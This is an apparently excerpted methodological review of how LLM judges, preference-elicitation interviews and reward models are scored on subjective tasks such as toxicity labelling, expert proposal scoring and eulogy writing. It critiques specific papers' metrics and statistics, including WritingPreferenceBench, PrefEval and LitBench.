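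The table also gives little reason to think Mistral Small has good judgement, because a judge that flagged every comment would produce the same kind of pattern. If a share s of the raters chose a toxic label, the share who would accept it is s + β(1 − s). This share reaches one half when 50% of raters choose "toxic" if β is 0, but when only 29% do if β is 0.3, and 17% if β is 0.4. So as β rises, more comments count as toxic, and a judge that flags everything agrees with more of the human decisions. The experiment does show that forced choices can fail to determine which of two judges is better, even when one looks ten times better under the usual assumption.

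The estimated amount of toxicity is just as sensitive. Raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the share of comments that counted as toxic.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader test, with 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial models. The largest loss from the usual method is 31%, compared with 34% in the earlier version. The 31% figure is better to cite because it doesn't rest on a single task, but it is still the worst case found and gives little indication of the typical loss.

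### Nine experts and their scores

We might expect experts to disagree less than casual raters. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well a language model could learn to score business proposals as individual experts do. AI systems had written the proposals from patents for a research competition. Three language-processing researchers and six people from the IT industry rated them on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage, and need for the product.

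Each expert also filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they set scores on each dimension, and why they would give particular scores to some example proposals. Lin and colleagues then tried to get one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce each expert's scores. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt with a few of the expert's scores as examples, fine-tuning (further training on the expert's scores), and model editing (a targeted change to a small part of the model). A prediction counted as correct only if it equalled the expert's score exactly. The test sets contained 438 proposals in all.

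With the plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 2.3% for one expert to 33.8% for another. The best method for each expert was between 22.8% and 45.9% accurate, and no method was best for everyone. When Lin and colleagues gave the editing method the expert's own scoring criteria as well as their background, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points. They suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. They also note that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so their answers may describe reasons that came to mind later. Both explanations cast doubt on using people's stated criteria as a substitute for their observed choices.

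About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% went up by one point and 25% went down by one. Lin and colleagues don't state how many scores they compared, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. This is weak evidence for any exact rate, but it shows that an expert's score can change.

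An expert's inconsistency limits a model's accuracy much as disagreement between people does. Suppose an expert who scored the same proposal many times would give it a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time, and a 4 a quarter of the time. Two of this expert's scores would match with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5%. A model that always predicted 3 would be right half the time. If the experts were like this, the best result of 45.9% would be close to the 50% ceiling.

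However, much of the model's failure had little to do with inconsistent experts. Their repeat scores never differed by more than one point, but the model missed by two or more on 54% of its predictions with a plain prompt and on 42% after editing. The edited models averaged 4.1% accuracy for innovativeness, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with up to 20 points. A model that does worse than chance probably has a systematic fault, such as scoring too high, which a stronger model or better training might correct.

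Lin and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between dimensions to how subjective each dimension is. Accuracy was 33% to 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, which they say a reader can judge mainly from the text, and below 10% for the other three. But when they introduce the data, they list market size among the subjective dimensions that often require outside knowledge. Their explanation may be right for technical validity and innovativeness, but they seem to have moved market size to the less subjective group after seeing the results.

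### Is disagreement noise?

Lin and colleagues conclude that experts can apply "different but still reasonable standards", so their disagreement should not always be removed. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), researchers traditionally treated disagreement as a sign of poor labels and blamed confusing tasks or inexperienced, uninformed or biased raters. They collected several labels per item partly to catch careless work. The newer perspectivist view is that disagreement can carry information about the people who disagree.

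The older view is right about some tasks. If 40% of raters prefer a solution to the baker's problem that gives 35 as the answer, they have made a mistake, and a majority vote will usually correct it. Even for the funeral speech, some people will skim both drafts and click at random. A method that treats every unusual rating as a perspective would preserve those random clicks along with the considered opinions.

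Averaging works when each rating is a common value plus a random error, because the errors tend to cancel, but it fails when there is no common value. If half of the mourners at a funeral rate a eulogy 5 out of 5 because it includes a prayer, and the other half rate it 1 for the same reason, the average is 3, which nobody gave. Adding raters would make this average more precise but no more useful. A writer who took the 3 to mean that the eulogy was mediocre might polish the style, which would satisfy neither group.

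Asking the same people twice can help show whether their disagreement is random error or a real difference in judgment. If it were only random error, people would contradict their own earlier ratings about as often as they contradict each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* compared the two rates and found that people agreed with themselves more than with each other in 16 of 17 sets of labels. The paper attributes the exception to a large number of poor Spanish labels. So at least some disagreement about the tone of a tweet reflects stable differences between people.

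A stable disagreement can still come from a mistake, though. Someone may misunderstand the instructions the same way every time, and a physicist in 1880 could have wrongly said every week that light needs a medium. To decide whether a minority has a reasonable standard or is making a mistake, an evaluator has to look at the reasons. In the case of the prayer, both the daughter and her brother can give reasons that don't depend on a factual error.

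On this test, the study of business proposals supports its own conclusion only weakly. It shows that some experts are harder for a model to imitate than others, but it does not report how often two experts gave the same proposal the same score, which is the figure to compare with the 37.5%. A changed score is also hard to interpret, because the expert may have been careless the first time or may have learnt something about the market since. The claim that experts can reasonably differ is still plausible, because judging whether a product is innovative means weighing things that people value differently.

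Guerdan and colleagues' model adds a cause of disagreement that both sides of this debate can overlook. The 40 people who would accept either answer about the joke gave different ratings because they had to choose one, not because they made errors or hold conflicting standards. An evaluator can check for this by adding one option to the form, and should rule it out before concluding that people hold different values.

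### Scoring against the whole distribution

If people legitimately differ, an evaluator can keep all their ratings and test whether a model predicts how they split. For a pair of drafts, the model gives a probability that a rater will prefer the first, and the evaluator compares that probability with the share of raters who do. A common measure is the average logarithmic penalty, which developers also use to fit reward models.

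Take two models and the same pairs as before. Both give the popular draft a probability of 95% in the lopsided pairs. In the close pairs, one model gives it 60% and the other gives it 95%. Both name the majority's choice every time, so each has a preference accuracy of 77.5% against random raters. Their penalties in the close pairs are very different:

first model: −0.6 × ln 0.60 − 0.4 × ln 0.40 = 0.67

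second model: −0.6 × ln 0.95 − 0.4 × ln 0.05 = 1.23

The second model's penalty is large because it gave almost no probability to the choice that 40% of raters made. The first model, which predicts the true split, has the lowest possible average penalty. Subtracting this minimum from a model's average penalty gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and 0.56 for the second model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these raters would score the two drafts 0.4 points apart in a close pair and 2.9 points apart in a lopsided one. Preference accuracy doesn't measure the difference between those gaps.

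The divergence depends on which distribution comes first in the formula. In the toxicity experiment, with β at 0, one order selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose decisions agreed with people's 61% of the time, and the other selected Mistral Small, whose decisions agreed 6% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a variant that gives the same result in either order. An evaluator who has response sets can instead compare the share of people who accept each option with the share that the judge predicts, for instance by averaging the squared differences. For the joke, the correct prediction would be 70% for "yes" and 70% for "no", which add up to more than 100% because undecided people count towards both.

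Estimating a distribution also takes many raters. If people split 60–40 on a pair, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, which makes a contested pair look settled, and they can never split exactly 60–40. With one rating per pair, every pair looks unanimous. The evaluator can still compute the average penalty over a large set, but can't tell which pairs people disagree about.

Even a perfectly estimated distribution describes only the people in the sample. The nine experts came from language research and the IT industry, and investors might have split differently on which proposals had a market. Choosing whose ratings count can change the result more than choosing between two measures of divergence.

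The split on each item also doesn't show who is in the minority. If 100 mourners divide 60 to 40 on each of ten questions about the speech, the same 40 people may be in the minority every time, or everyone may be in the minority on a few questions. A model could predict all ten splits correctly in either case. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to record which rater gave which answer, as Lin and colleagues did with their experts.

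A good prediction of how people split also doesn't determine what a system should write. Lin and colleagues propose systems that present several plausible judgements and indicate how uncertain they are, which would suit someone comparing business proposals, but the daughter needs one speech. A system could always produce the kind of draft that most people prefer, or it could produce each kind as often as people prefer it. The second policy reflects the range of human taste better, but it would match a random rater only 71.25% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the first. An evaluator who ranks systems by preference accuracy will therefore favour the system that never produces the less popular kind of draft, even when the daughter would prefer it.

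## How do preference elicitation studies score themselves?

Preference elicitation studies avoid disagreement between raters by asking one person what they want and then testing how well a system predicts that person's decisions. The researcher still has to choose what the person decides about, when they decide it, and how much credit to give an uncertain prediction.

### Five minutes of questions

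A 2023 study by Li and colleagues illustrates these choices. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about one of three topics, and they then made yes-or-no decisions about new cases. Some said whether they would read particular articles, judging by the website, title and a short description. Others said whether it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in various situations, or whether strings of text looked like valid email addresses. Li and colleagues chose these topics because none has a single correct behaviour that a model could have learned in training.

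GPT-4 interviewed participants in one of three ways. It asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge, such as an imaginary article about fusion cuisine. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of what they wanted. For articles, two more groups labelled real news stories, which a program picked either at random or for variety. GPT-4 then read what each person had written and estimated the probability that they would answer yes to each new case.

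Li and colleagues scored these estimates by the probability given to the answer the person chose, which they call p(correct). Suppose GPT-4 puts the chance that Pat would read an article on Roman concrete at 0.8. If Pat says yes, the prediction scores 0.8, and if Pat says no, it scores 0.2. Accuracy with a cut-off at 0.5 would score it 1 or 0, the same as a prediction of 0.51. Li and colleagues preferred p(correct) because five minutes of elicitation may not reveal what someone thinks about every article, and it is useful for a system to report how uncertain it is. Plain yes-or-no answers also caused a practical problem, because in pilot tests GPT-4 sometimes predicted "yes" for every case, or "no" for every case.

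However, p(correct) doesn't reward honest uncertainty. Suppose the interview really leaves a 70% chance that Pat would read the article. On average, a system would then score

if it reports 0.7: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

if it reports 1: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

The exaggerated prediction scores better on p(correct). The logarithmic penalty doesn't have this flaw, because it is lowest on average when the prediction matches the true probability. Nobody trained GPT-4 to maximise p(correct), so it hadn't learned to exaggerate, but an interview method that happens to produce bolder estimates could still look better than it is. Li and colleagues also report the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which doesn't depend on boldness. The general pattern on this measure was the same, but the gains were smaller and more variable.

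They also wanted to reward methods that learn quickly, so they computed how much p(correct) had risen since before the first question after each minute of the interview, and took the area under that curve. In a five-minute interview, a method that gains 0.10 in the first minute and nothing afterward has an area of 0.45. A method that gains 0.02 every minute also ends at 0.10, but its area is only 0.25. Rewarding speed makes sense if users tend to give up halfway through. But the daughter who needs a funeral speech might gladly answer questions for an hour, and for her only the final gain would matter.

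### How much the interviews helped

The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of method and topic. Interviews improved predictions on all three topics compared with GPT-4's guesses before any contact with the user. For email addresses, though, the improvement was statistically significant only when GPT-4 generated examples.

Interviews beat descriptions that users wrote themselves in 6 of 10 settings at the end of the five minutes, and in 7 of 10 when the score took time into account. (Three kinds of interview on three topics make nine combinations, so it is unclear what the tenth setting was.) Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions on every topic, but the moral topic had too few participants to rule out chance. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. These results modestly favour asking questions, but the sample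 was small and limited to English speakers in the United States.

An interview can only help if people differ, since otherwise the model could give everyone the same answers. Li and colleagues measured how much people differed using entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when people split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average across questions was 0.77 bits. If every question had this entropy, people would split about 77 to 23 on each, and always guessing the more popular answer would be right about 77% of the time. If instead 77% of the questions split people evenly and the rest were unanimous, the same strategy would be right only 61.5% of the time. Its true accuracy must lie between these figures, because some questions divided people much more than others.

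Li and colleagues measured the gains relative to GPT-4's own first guess, not the most popular answer, so some of the gains may come from information about people in general in the interviews. For example, if one person, Pat, says that stealing bread for a starving child is fine, GPT-4 may also become better at predicting the answers of another person, Avery. A researcher could find out how much of the gain is specific to Pat by giving the model Avery's interview and asking it to predict Pat's answers.

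### Choosing the most informative question

Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask informative questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates which question would be most informative. A language model lists ten features that might matter to a user, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model then tracks how much weight the user might give each feature. If Pat's weight is +1 for science and −1 for sport, a science article scores two points above a sports article, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that Pat will choose the science article.

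Before each question, the program uses many sets of weights that might describe Pat's preferences. If Pat would choose option A under half of them and option B under the other half, the answer will halve the possibilities, a gain of 1 bit. If Pat would choose A under nine tenths of them, the expected gain is only 0.47 bits. The program picks the comparison with the largest expected gain, and a language model puts it into words. Pat's choice then changes the probability of each set of weights.

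Handa and colleagues ran each version of their experiment with about 40 people. After five minutes of questions, each participant made 15 choices between pairs of New York Times articles. The study returned to accuracy as its measure and added up the gains over time, much as Li and colleagues had done with p(correct). Every test question was a forced choice, so a wrong prediction about someone who would have read neither article counted as much as a wrong prediction about someone with a strong preference.

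Handa and colleagues' most useful comparison for scoring kept the questions the same and changed only the predictor. A statistical model predicted people's choices better than a language model that had read the same answers. A preference elicitation score therefore depends on both the questions and the predictor, so good questions can score poorly if the predictor uses the answers badly. The study also compared questions with the predictor held fixed, and its calculated questions scored higher than comparisons that a language model had made up.

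### A verdict is not a text

Some tasks only require a system to predict a person's yes or no. For example, a program that accepts or rejects email addresses needs to make the decisions its user would make, so the accuracy of its predictions directly measures how well it works. This is nearly true of a news app, although a reader might say yes to a headline and then find the article dull.

With the funeral speech, by contrast, a system could score well and still write a bad speech. After an interview, it might predict correctly that the daughter would accept a joke about her father's cooking, reject a prayer, and want the story of the rescue at sea. But even a p(correct) of 0.95 on such questions wouldn't measure the order of the stories, the rhythm of the sentences, whether the joke is funny, or the many other choices that the researcher didn't think to turn into test cases.

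A system could also lose points for misjudging how the daughter would vote on some borderline jokes, yet write her a wonderful speech that contains none of them. These studies therefore give good evidence that a short conversation can carry information about someone's preferences, but much weaker evidence that a system can use that information to write something the person will like.

### Preferences that form during the questions

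For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with users' written descriptions than with no description. Li and colleagues say this could be noise, but they also found that some people stated rules that differed from their later decisions. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted user@domain.edu.

The participant may have forgotten about universities or meant the rule only as a rough guide. In either case, a better interview could have revealed the right answer. But the participant may have had no opinion about .edu addresses until one appeared on the screen. If so, no earlier interview could have revealed the preference, because the test created the preference that served as its ground truth.

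People often seem to work out a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists have studied these "constructed preferences" for decades. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for more money to sell the riskier one. If they had been reading off a stored ranking, both methods should have given the same order. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

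People can still have stable preferences. Someone who hates fish will probably give the same answer however a researcher asks. People are more likely to construct their preferences as they answer when the choice is unfamiliar or has several aspects that are hard to compare. Both are true of a funeral speech, which the daughter has probably never commissioned before. If a system asks about humour first, she may come to see humour as the main decision, whereas a question about her father's faith might have led her to focus on something else.

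Li and colleagues found other signs that people discover some of their preferences during the study. Before the test, participants who had written descriptions of their preferences rated from 1 to 7 how well they had covered them. After they saw the test cases, the average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread. Participants also said that the interviews raised issues they hadn't considered, especially about bread and email addresses. When GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing from a large corporation, the participant said that it would be fine to do it to feed a family but not to get back at the corporation. We can't tell whether the participant already drew that distinction or drew it because of the question.

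If questions can shape preferences, an interview might get a high score by making people more predictable. A system that repeatedly asks Pat about science could lead Pat to think "I'm a science reader" and to choose accordingly in the test. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the share of people who said yes to each case after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were similar.

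This is some evidence against large shifts in one direction, but it doesn't show that interviews leave preferences unchanged. The comparison used different people, so if interviews pushed half the participants towards yes and the other half towards no, the shares would stay the same. Everyone in the comparison had also just spent several minutes thinking about the topic, and writing a rule may shape preferences as much as answering questions does. During the test, participants could look back at what they had said. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition if it differed from their earlier statements, but couldn't check whether they did. A stronger test would ask the same people about the same cases before the interview, right after it and a month later.

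### Inventing the preference

A researcher can remove this uncertainty by making up the preference. Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) did this in *APRICOT* for a robot that puts groceries in a refrigerator. They generated 100 test cases, each with a rule such as "fruit goes on the left side of the top shelf." The system saw two examples of someone following the rule and could then ask yes-or-no questions, chosen by expected information gain. A language model given the rule answered as the user.

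The system inferred the right preference in 58 of the 100 cases, with an average of 2.15 questions. A version that only summarised the examples got 35 right, and two versions in which a language model ran the questioning got 39 and 43. Wang and colleagues call this figure "preference accuracy", but it does not involve preference pairs. An inferred rule counted as right if the plan it produced also fully satisfied the invented rule. This test is lenient because a wrong rule can still produce a plan that passes. For example, if the invented rule puts all fruit except berries on the top shelf and the system infers that all fruit goes there, it passes whenever there are no berries to put away.

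Here the target is completely stable, but the simulated user can answer questions about it incorrectly. Wang and colleagues traced nine of the 42 failures (21.4%) to the simulated user giving a wrong answer about its own rule, so the system lost those points because of a fault in the test. For the more complex rules, asking many questions even lowered the score, which they attribute to the language models' mistakes in answering. Another eight failures came from disagreement about categories, which made even an invented rule ambiguous. The examples treated tomatoes as vegetables, while the model treated them as fruit.

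A better model would make the simulated user's mistakes rarer, but invented preferences have a deeper limitation. A high score on this test shows only that a method can recover a definite rule from someone who has one and reports it reliably. Many people have such rules for their refrigerators, but the daughter has none for the speech, and a simulated user can't reproduce her hesitation unless somebody first works out how people hesitate.

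Li and colleagues checked whether simulated users could stand in for people. They gave GPT-4 short descriptions to act out, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons or a person who follows Kant's ethics. They then tested whether the interview methods that did well with these characters also did well with humans. The methods generally did for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions about stealing bread. Li and colleagues suggest that a single description may be too crude to capture how people reason about morality. That seems plausible, since few people apply one ethical theory to every case. The simulated users failed on the topic where a researcher would have the most trouble noticing the failure, because there is no independent way to say what a realistic answer would be.

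### One satisfactory answer out of four

A multiple-choice test can give a personal request an answer key. In PrefEval, a benchmark for following users' preferences, a user who dislikes fish might ask for a Japanese dish. The benchmark offers four answers, only one of which a human annotator has marked as satisfactory. The preference is part of the question, so nobody has to ask the user anything further.

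Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *PREF*, used 200 such questions to test a way of scoring personalised answers. A language model first lists what a good answer to the question needs, then reorders and extends the list to fit the user's preference, and finally scores each candidate answer against it. These are the percentages of questions on which each approach picked the marked answer, where random guessing would get 25%:

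| Approach | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder of the preference | 27 | 37 | 34 |
| One sentence telling the model to consider the preference | 84 | 91 | 88 |
| List of criteria fitted to the user | 92 | 97 | 92 |

Most of the improvement comes from the one-sentence reminder, though Fu and colleagues emphasise the last row. The reminder added 54 to 57 points, and the list of criteria added another 4 to 8. These models apparently struggled mainly with taking the preference into account at all. Once they did, they could usually tell which dish contained fish.

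A high score on PrefEval shows that a system respects a user's stated preference. That is valuable, since a system that keeps recommending sushi to a user who dislikes fish has clearly failed. But the test has only one acceptable answer by design, whereas a real user with that preference would be happy with dozens of Japanese dishes and would like some much more than others.

The problem gets worse when Fu and colleagues go beyond accuracy and measure average squared error, treating 10 as the correct score for the marked answer and 0 as correct for the other three. Suppose a scorer gives the marked answer 10, two others 0, and the last one 4 because it is well written and only slightly unsuitable. Its error is 4² / 4 = 4, which is worse than the 1.87 of the best model in the study. The scorer may well be right that the last answer deserves some credit, but the annotator recorded only which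 answer was satisfactory, and Fu and colleagues assigned the zeros.

### The user's own writing

*Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues, 2024) scored generated texts by how close they were to what a person had really written. It used emails by employees of the energy company Enron, product reviews from Amazon, and articles from The New Yorker. For each text, a language model listed the main points. A small model trained on the same person's texts wrote rules about style, and a large model turned the points and rules into a new text.

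Unlike the interview studies, this one tests generated text. GPT-4o and human raters saw the real text beside the outputs of the different methods and picked the output that matched it best. The results are win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks one method over another. Against the same large model without the rules, the new method won 74.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and 84.5% with human raters. (How far to trust such judges is a question for later.)

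Shashidhar and colleagues also ran a version of the swap that would have helped interpret the interviews. They trained five small models, each on a different sender's emails, and had every model help write emails for all five senders. Each model did best for the sender it was trained on. This is good evidence that the models learned something specific to each sender, not just how to write better business emails. The New Yorker articles can't provide the same evidence, because the collection had 401 authors and the aim was to reproduce the magazine's style.

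The raters only had to judge resemblance to the real email, which is easier than knowing what the Enron employees liked. The real email served as a reference answer, but it may not be what the sender would have wanted from an assistant. Someone who writes curt emails because they are busy might prefer a warmer version. Shashidhar and colleagues call the real text the ground truth, but it only records what the person wrote on that occasion. A high score shows that a system can imitate someone. For the daughter, this could help a speech sound as if she had written it, but it would be a mistake if the only samples were her emails to colleagues.

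### Multiple choice beside a model's ratings

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) scores the same systems in two ways. Its test questions describe a situation in which people with opposite preferences, such as a cautious person and a risk-taker, would act differently. In the multiple-choice version, a label on each option records which preference it expresses, and the model has to pick an option that fits the preference it has been given. In the open-ended version, the model writes its own answer, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10 how well the answer fits the preference.

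Their method, paired fine-tuning, trains one model on both sides of each conflict at once. On one of their two datasets, it raised a Llama model's multiple-choice accuracy from 71.33% to 96.67%. The headline claims need some care, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same paired data also reached 96.67%. The abstract gives 8.69 as the highest open-ended rating, but the results list 8.93 for direct preference optimisation on paired data. In places, the paper describes GPT-4o's ratings as human evaluation.

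The two measures can move in opposite directions. On the other dataset, Wang and colleagues trained the Llama model on only one side of each conflict. Its accuracy in picking options for that side rose from 55.48% to 88.25%, while GPT-4o's rating of the answers it wrote for that side fell from 8.27 to 8.02. The fall is small and may be partly noise, but the ratings give no sign that the model got better at writing answers that fit a preference, even though it got much better at recognising them.

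Accuracy also depended heavily on the task format, even with the same preferences and situations. When models had to select every option that fit the preference instead of the best one, accuracy dropped from 88.88% to 62.33% for the Llama model with paired fine-tuning, and from 55.91% to 11.64% for one small model without extra training.

High accuracy on this test shows that a model can distinguish cautious options from risky ones, and a high rating shows that GPT-4o classifies the model's writing as cautious. Neither shows that a cautious person would want the answer, since someone can be careful with money and still find a cautious letter of advice tedious.

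### Letting the user judge the text

In the experiments described here, the person whose preference counts never judges a text written for them. In an experiment on the funeral speech, a system could interview the daughter and write two drafts, one using all her answers and one leaving out her answers about style. She would then choose between the drafts without knowing which was which.

Both drafts would have to use the same facts about her father. Otherwise the draft from the interview might win because it mentioned his years at sea, even if the system had learned nothing about her taste. A third draft, based on another mourner's answers about style, would show whether her own answers made the difference.

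Constructed preferences would still complicate the result. If the interview persuaded her that a good speech needs humour, she may choose the funny draft for that reason. The researcher could ask other bereaved people to choose between drafts before any interview about style, but their choices might be less considered. It would also help to ask the daughter again after the funeral, when she has read the speech aloud and seen how people responded. Her answer might change, so the researcher would have to decide in advance which answer to use as the label.

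## How do reward models fare when only taste separates two answers?

Developers can't ask a bereaved daughter to compare drafts of her father's eulogy thousands of times, so they train a reward model on other people's choices and use its scores instead. Such a model may do well when one draft gets his name wrong. Its task is harder when both drafts are correct and fluent but one is more moving. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tests reward models on such pairs across 51 kinds of writing, including eulogies.

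### Making the pairs

Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of these for having serious grammatical errors, contradicting the facts or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then rated responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative enough to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, and a 1 formulaic. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the two texts didn't differ greatly in other ways, such as length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

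With the contested pairs removed, high accuracy should be possible. The two scores differed by an average of 1.3 points in English and 1.4 in Chinese, so the annotators usually saw a clear difference.

Some of that difference may reflect length rather than taste. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at about 962 and 792 words. Ying and colleagues still describe the pairs as matched for length, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of them, repeats the description. Neither paper gives the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer text, so we can't tell how much a model could gain by favoring longer texts.

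The median rejected Chinese text scored only 1. The annotators' guidelines compare such a text to a middle-school essay and mention rigid templates and awkward word choice. A model could get many of these pairs right by noticing clumsy writing, which is easier than choosing between two competent eulogies.

### Seven reward models and fourteen judges

Ying and colleagues tested four score-only reward models, which output a number for each text, and three reasoning reward models, which write an assessment before choosing. They also used 14 general language models as judges. The score-only models averaged 52.7% accuracy and the judges 53.9%, barely above chance. The best reasoning reward model reached 81.8%.

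| Reward model | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Score only | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Score only | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8 | 73.3 |

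They conclude that current training mostly teaches models to detect errors, and that judging taste may require a model to reason first. The abstract reports 81.8% for reasoning reward models in general, but only one of the three tested reached this figure, and only in English. The three average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese.

The average for score-only models is misleading in the other direction, because RM-Mistral scored 62.6%, well above chance. On 1,200 pairs, random guessing would score within three points of 50% about 95% of the time. RM-Mistral clearly picked up something about the annotators' taste, and in English it did as well as the larger DeepSeek-based reasoning model. The judges' scores also varied widely, from 46.4% to 68.7% in English. These judges were leading systems in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

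Two rows of the full results look like a mistake. In English, AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have the same accuracy in seven of the eight genres, and 48.0% and 49.0% in the eighth. AceMath is a small model built for mathematics and Skywork-Gemma is a general model almost four times its size, so someone probably copied one row into the other. A version of the paper from January 2026 still has both rows.

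Leaving out either row would raise the score-only average only slightly, from 52.7% to 53.5%. But Ying and colleagues also claim that larger score-only models do no better than small ones. In English, that claim depends on Skywork-Gemma's row, which may be the wrong one.

### Eleven poems and some unpopular scripts

Ying and colleagues call the differences between genres their most concerning discovery, and according to the abstract, individual models range from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where almost every model's score is a multiple of one eleventh. That category therefore probably has only 11 pairs, although the paper gives 20 as the minimum. If so, the two scores correspond to two and nine right answers out of 11. Random guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% about one time in 15, and with 21 models and eight genres in each language, the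 study had many chances to produce one.

In Chinese, the larger reasoning model's scores varied more across genres than the smaller model's, with a standard deviation of 13.2 rather than 9.8. The paper also says the larger model was more consistent across genres, but it compares the smaller model's 9.8 in Chinese with the larger model's 5.5 in English.

The English scriptwriting results are more revealing, though they seem to cover only 23 pairs. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and three scored 17.4%. These judges could apparently tell the scripts apart but tended to choose the one the annotators had rejected.

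The judges' low score may come partly from a difference in criteria. The annotators' guidelines for scripts mention stage directions, sound effects and props, while the judges' instructions mention only creativity, style and emotional resonance. If this difference did lower the score, better instructions might raise it.

### Does reasoning make the difference?

The table offers little evidence that reasoning explains the best result. Two reasoning models of the same size, both from the RM-R1 series, scored 25 points apart in English. Reasoning didn't reliably help the judges either. OpenAI's o3, which is built to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, and Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between the judges' reasoning ability and their accuracy.

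A better test would be to train similar models on the same preference pairs, with and without reasoning. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this. It used pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. After training on almost 44,000 pairs, a score-only reward model and one that generates its verdict as text both picked the preferred story in 78% of new pairs. The best judge without such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%.

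So a score-only model can get far above 52.7% on creative writing if its training data contain the right kind of comparison. This doesn't quite refute the claim about taste, because a story with more upvotes may also have fewer mistakes. Ying and colleagues object that votes also depend on popularity and timing. LitBench reduces this problem by filtering for posting time and length, but readers who vote on Reddit may still value different things than trained annotators do.

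### How much of the drop is due to taste?

Reward models score 52.7% on the paper's own pairs, compared with 95% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, where many pairs contain an unsafe or incorrect answer. Ying and colleagues attribute the 42-point drop to the removal of errors and other objective differences.

The 95% is a score for leading reward models, but the 52.7% is an average that includes a mathematics model, so it is fairer to compare a single model's scores on both tests. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists 93.1% on RewardBench for the Llama-based Skywork model. The same model, perhaps in a slightly different version, scored 53.1% on the English writing pairs, so the drop is about as large.

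Noisier labels could account for part of it. Suppose a reward model picks the better text with probability a, and a share e of the labels are wrong at random. Then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

No model can predict random labeling mistakes, so the best English result of 81.8% suggests that at most about 18.2% of the English labels are randomly wrong. With that much noise, a reward model with a true accuracy of 95% would score about 79%. The score-only models average 52% in English, so noise leaves roughly 26 points unexplained. In Chinese, where the best result is 73.3%, the same calculation gives 71% and leaves about 18 points unexplained.

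The rest could be due to taste or to unfamiliar material. Zhang and colleagues tested eight reward models that scored about 90% or more on RewardBench, and all of them fell below 80% on tasks with long source texts, such as summarising news articles. The labels came from o3, which agreed with people on 81% of a sample. They depended particularly on invented and missing information, so reward models' scores can drop a lot even when errors help decide which answer is better.

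A researcher could isolate taste by running the same pairs of eulogies through a reward model twice, first as written and then with the father's profession wrong in the worse eulogy. If accuracy rose from 53% to 95%, the lack of factual errors in the original pairs would explain the drop in accuracy. If it rose only to 70%, the reward model would also be having trouble with eulogies in general.

### Picking one story out of four

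*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the harder one-against-three format of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Each of its 1,133 items has one preferred story and three others with the same premise. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%.

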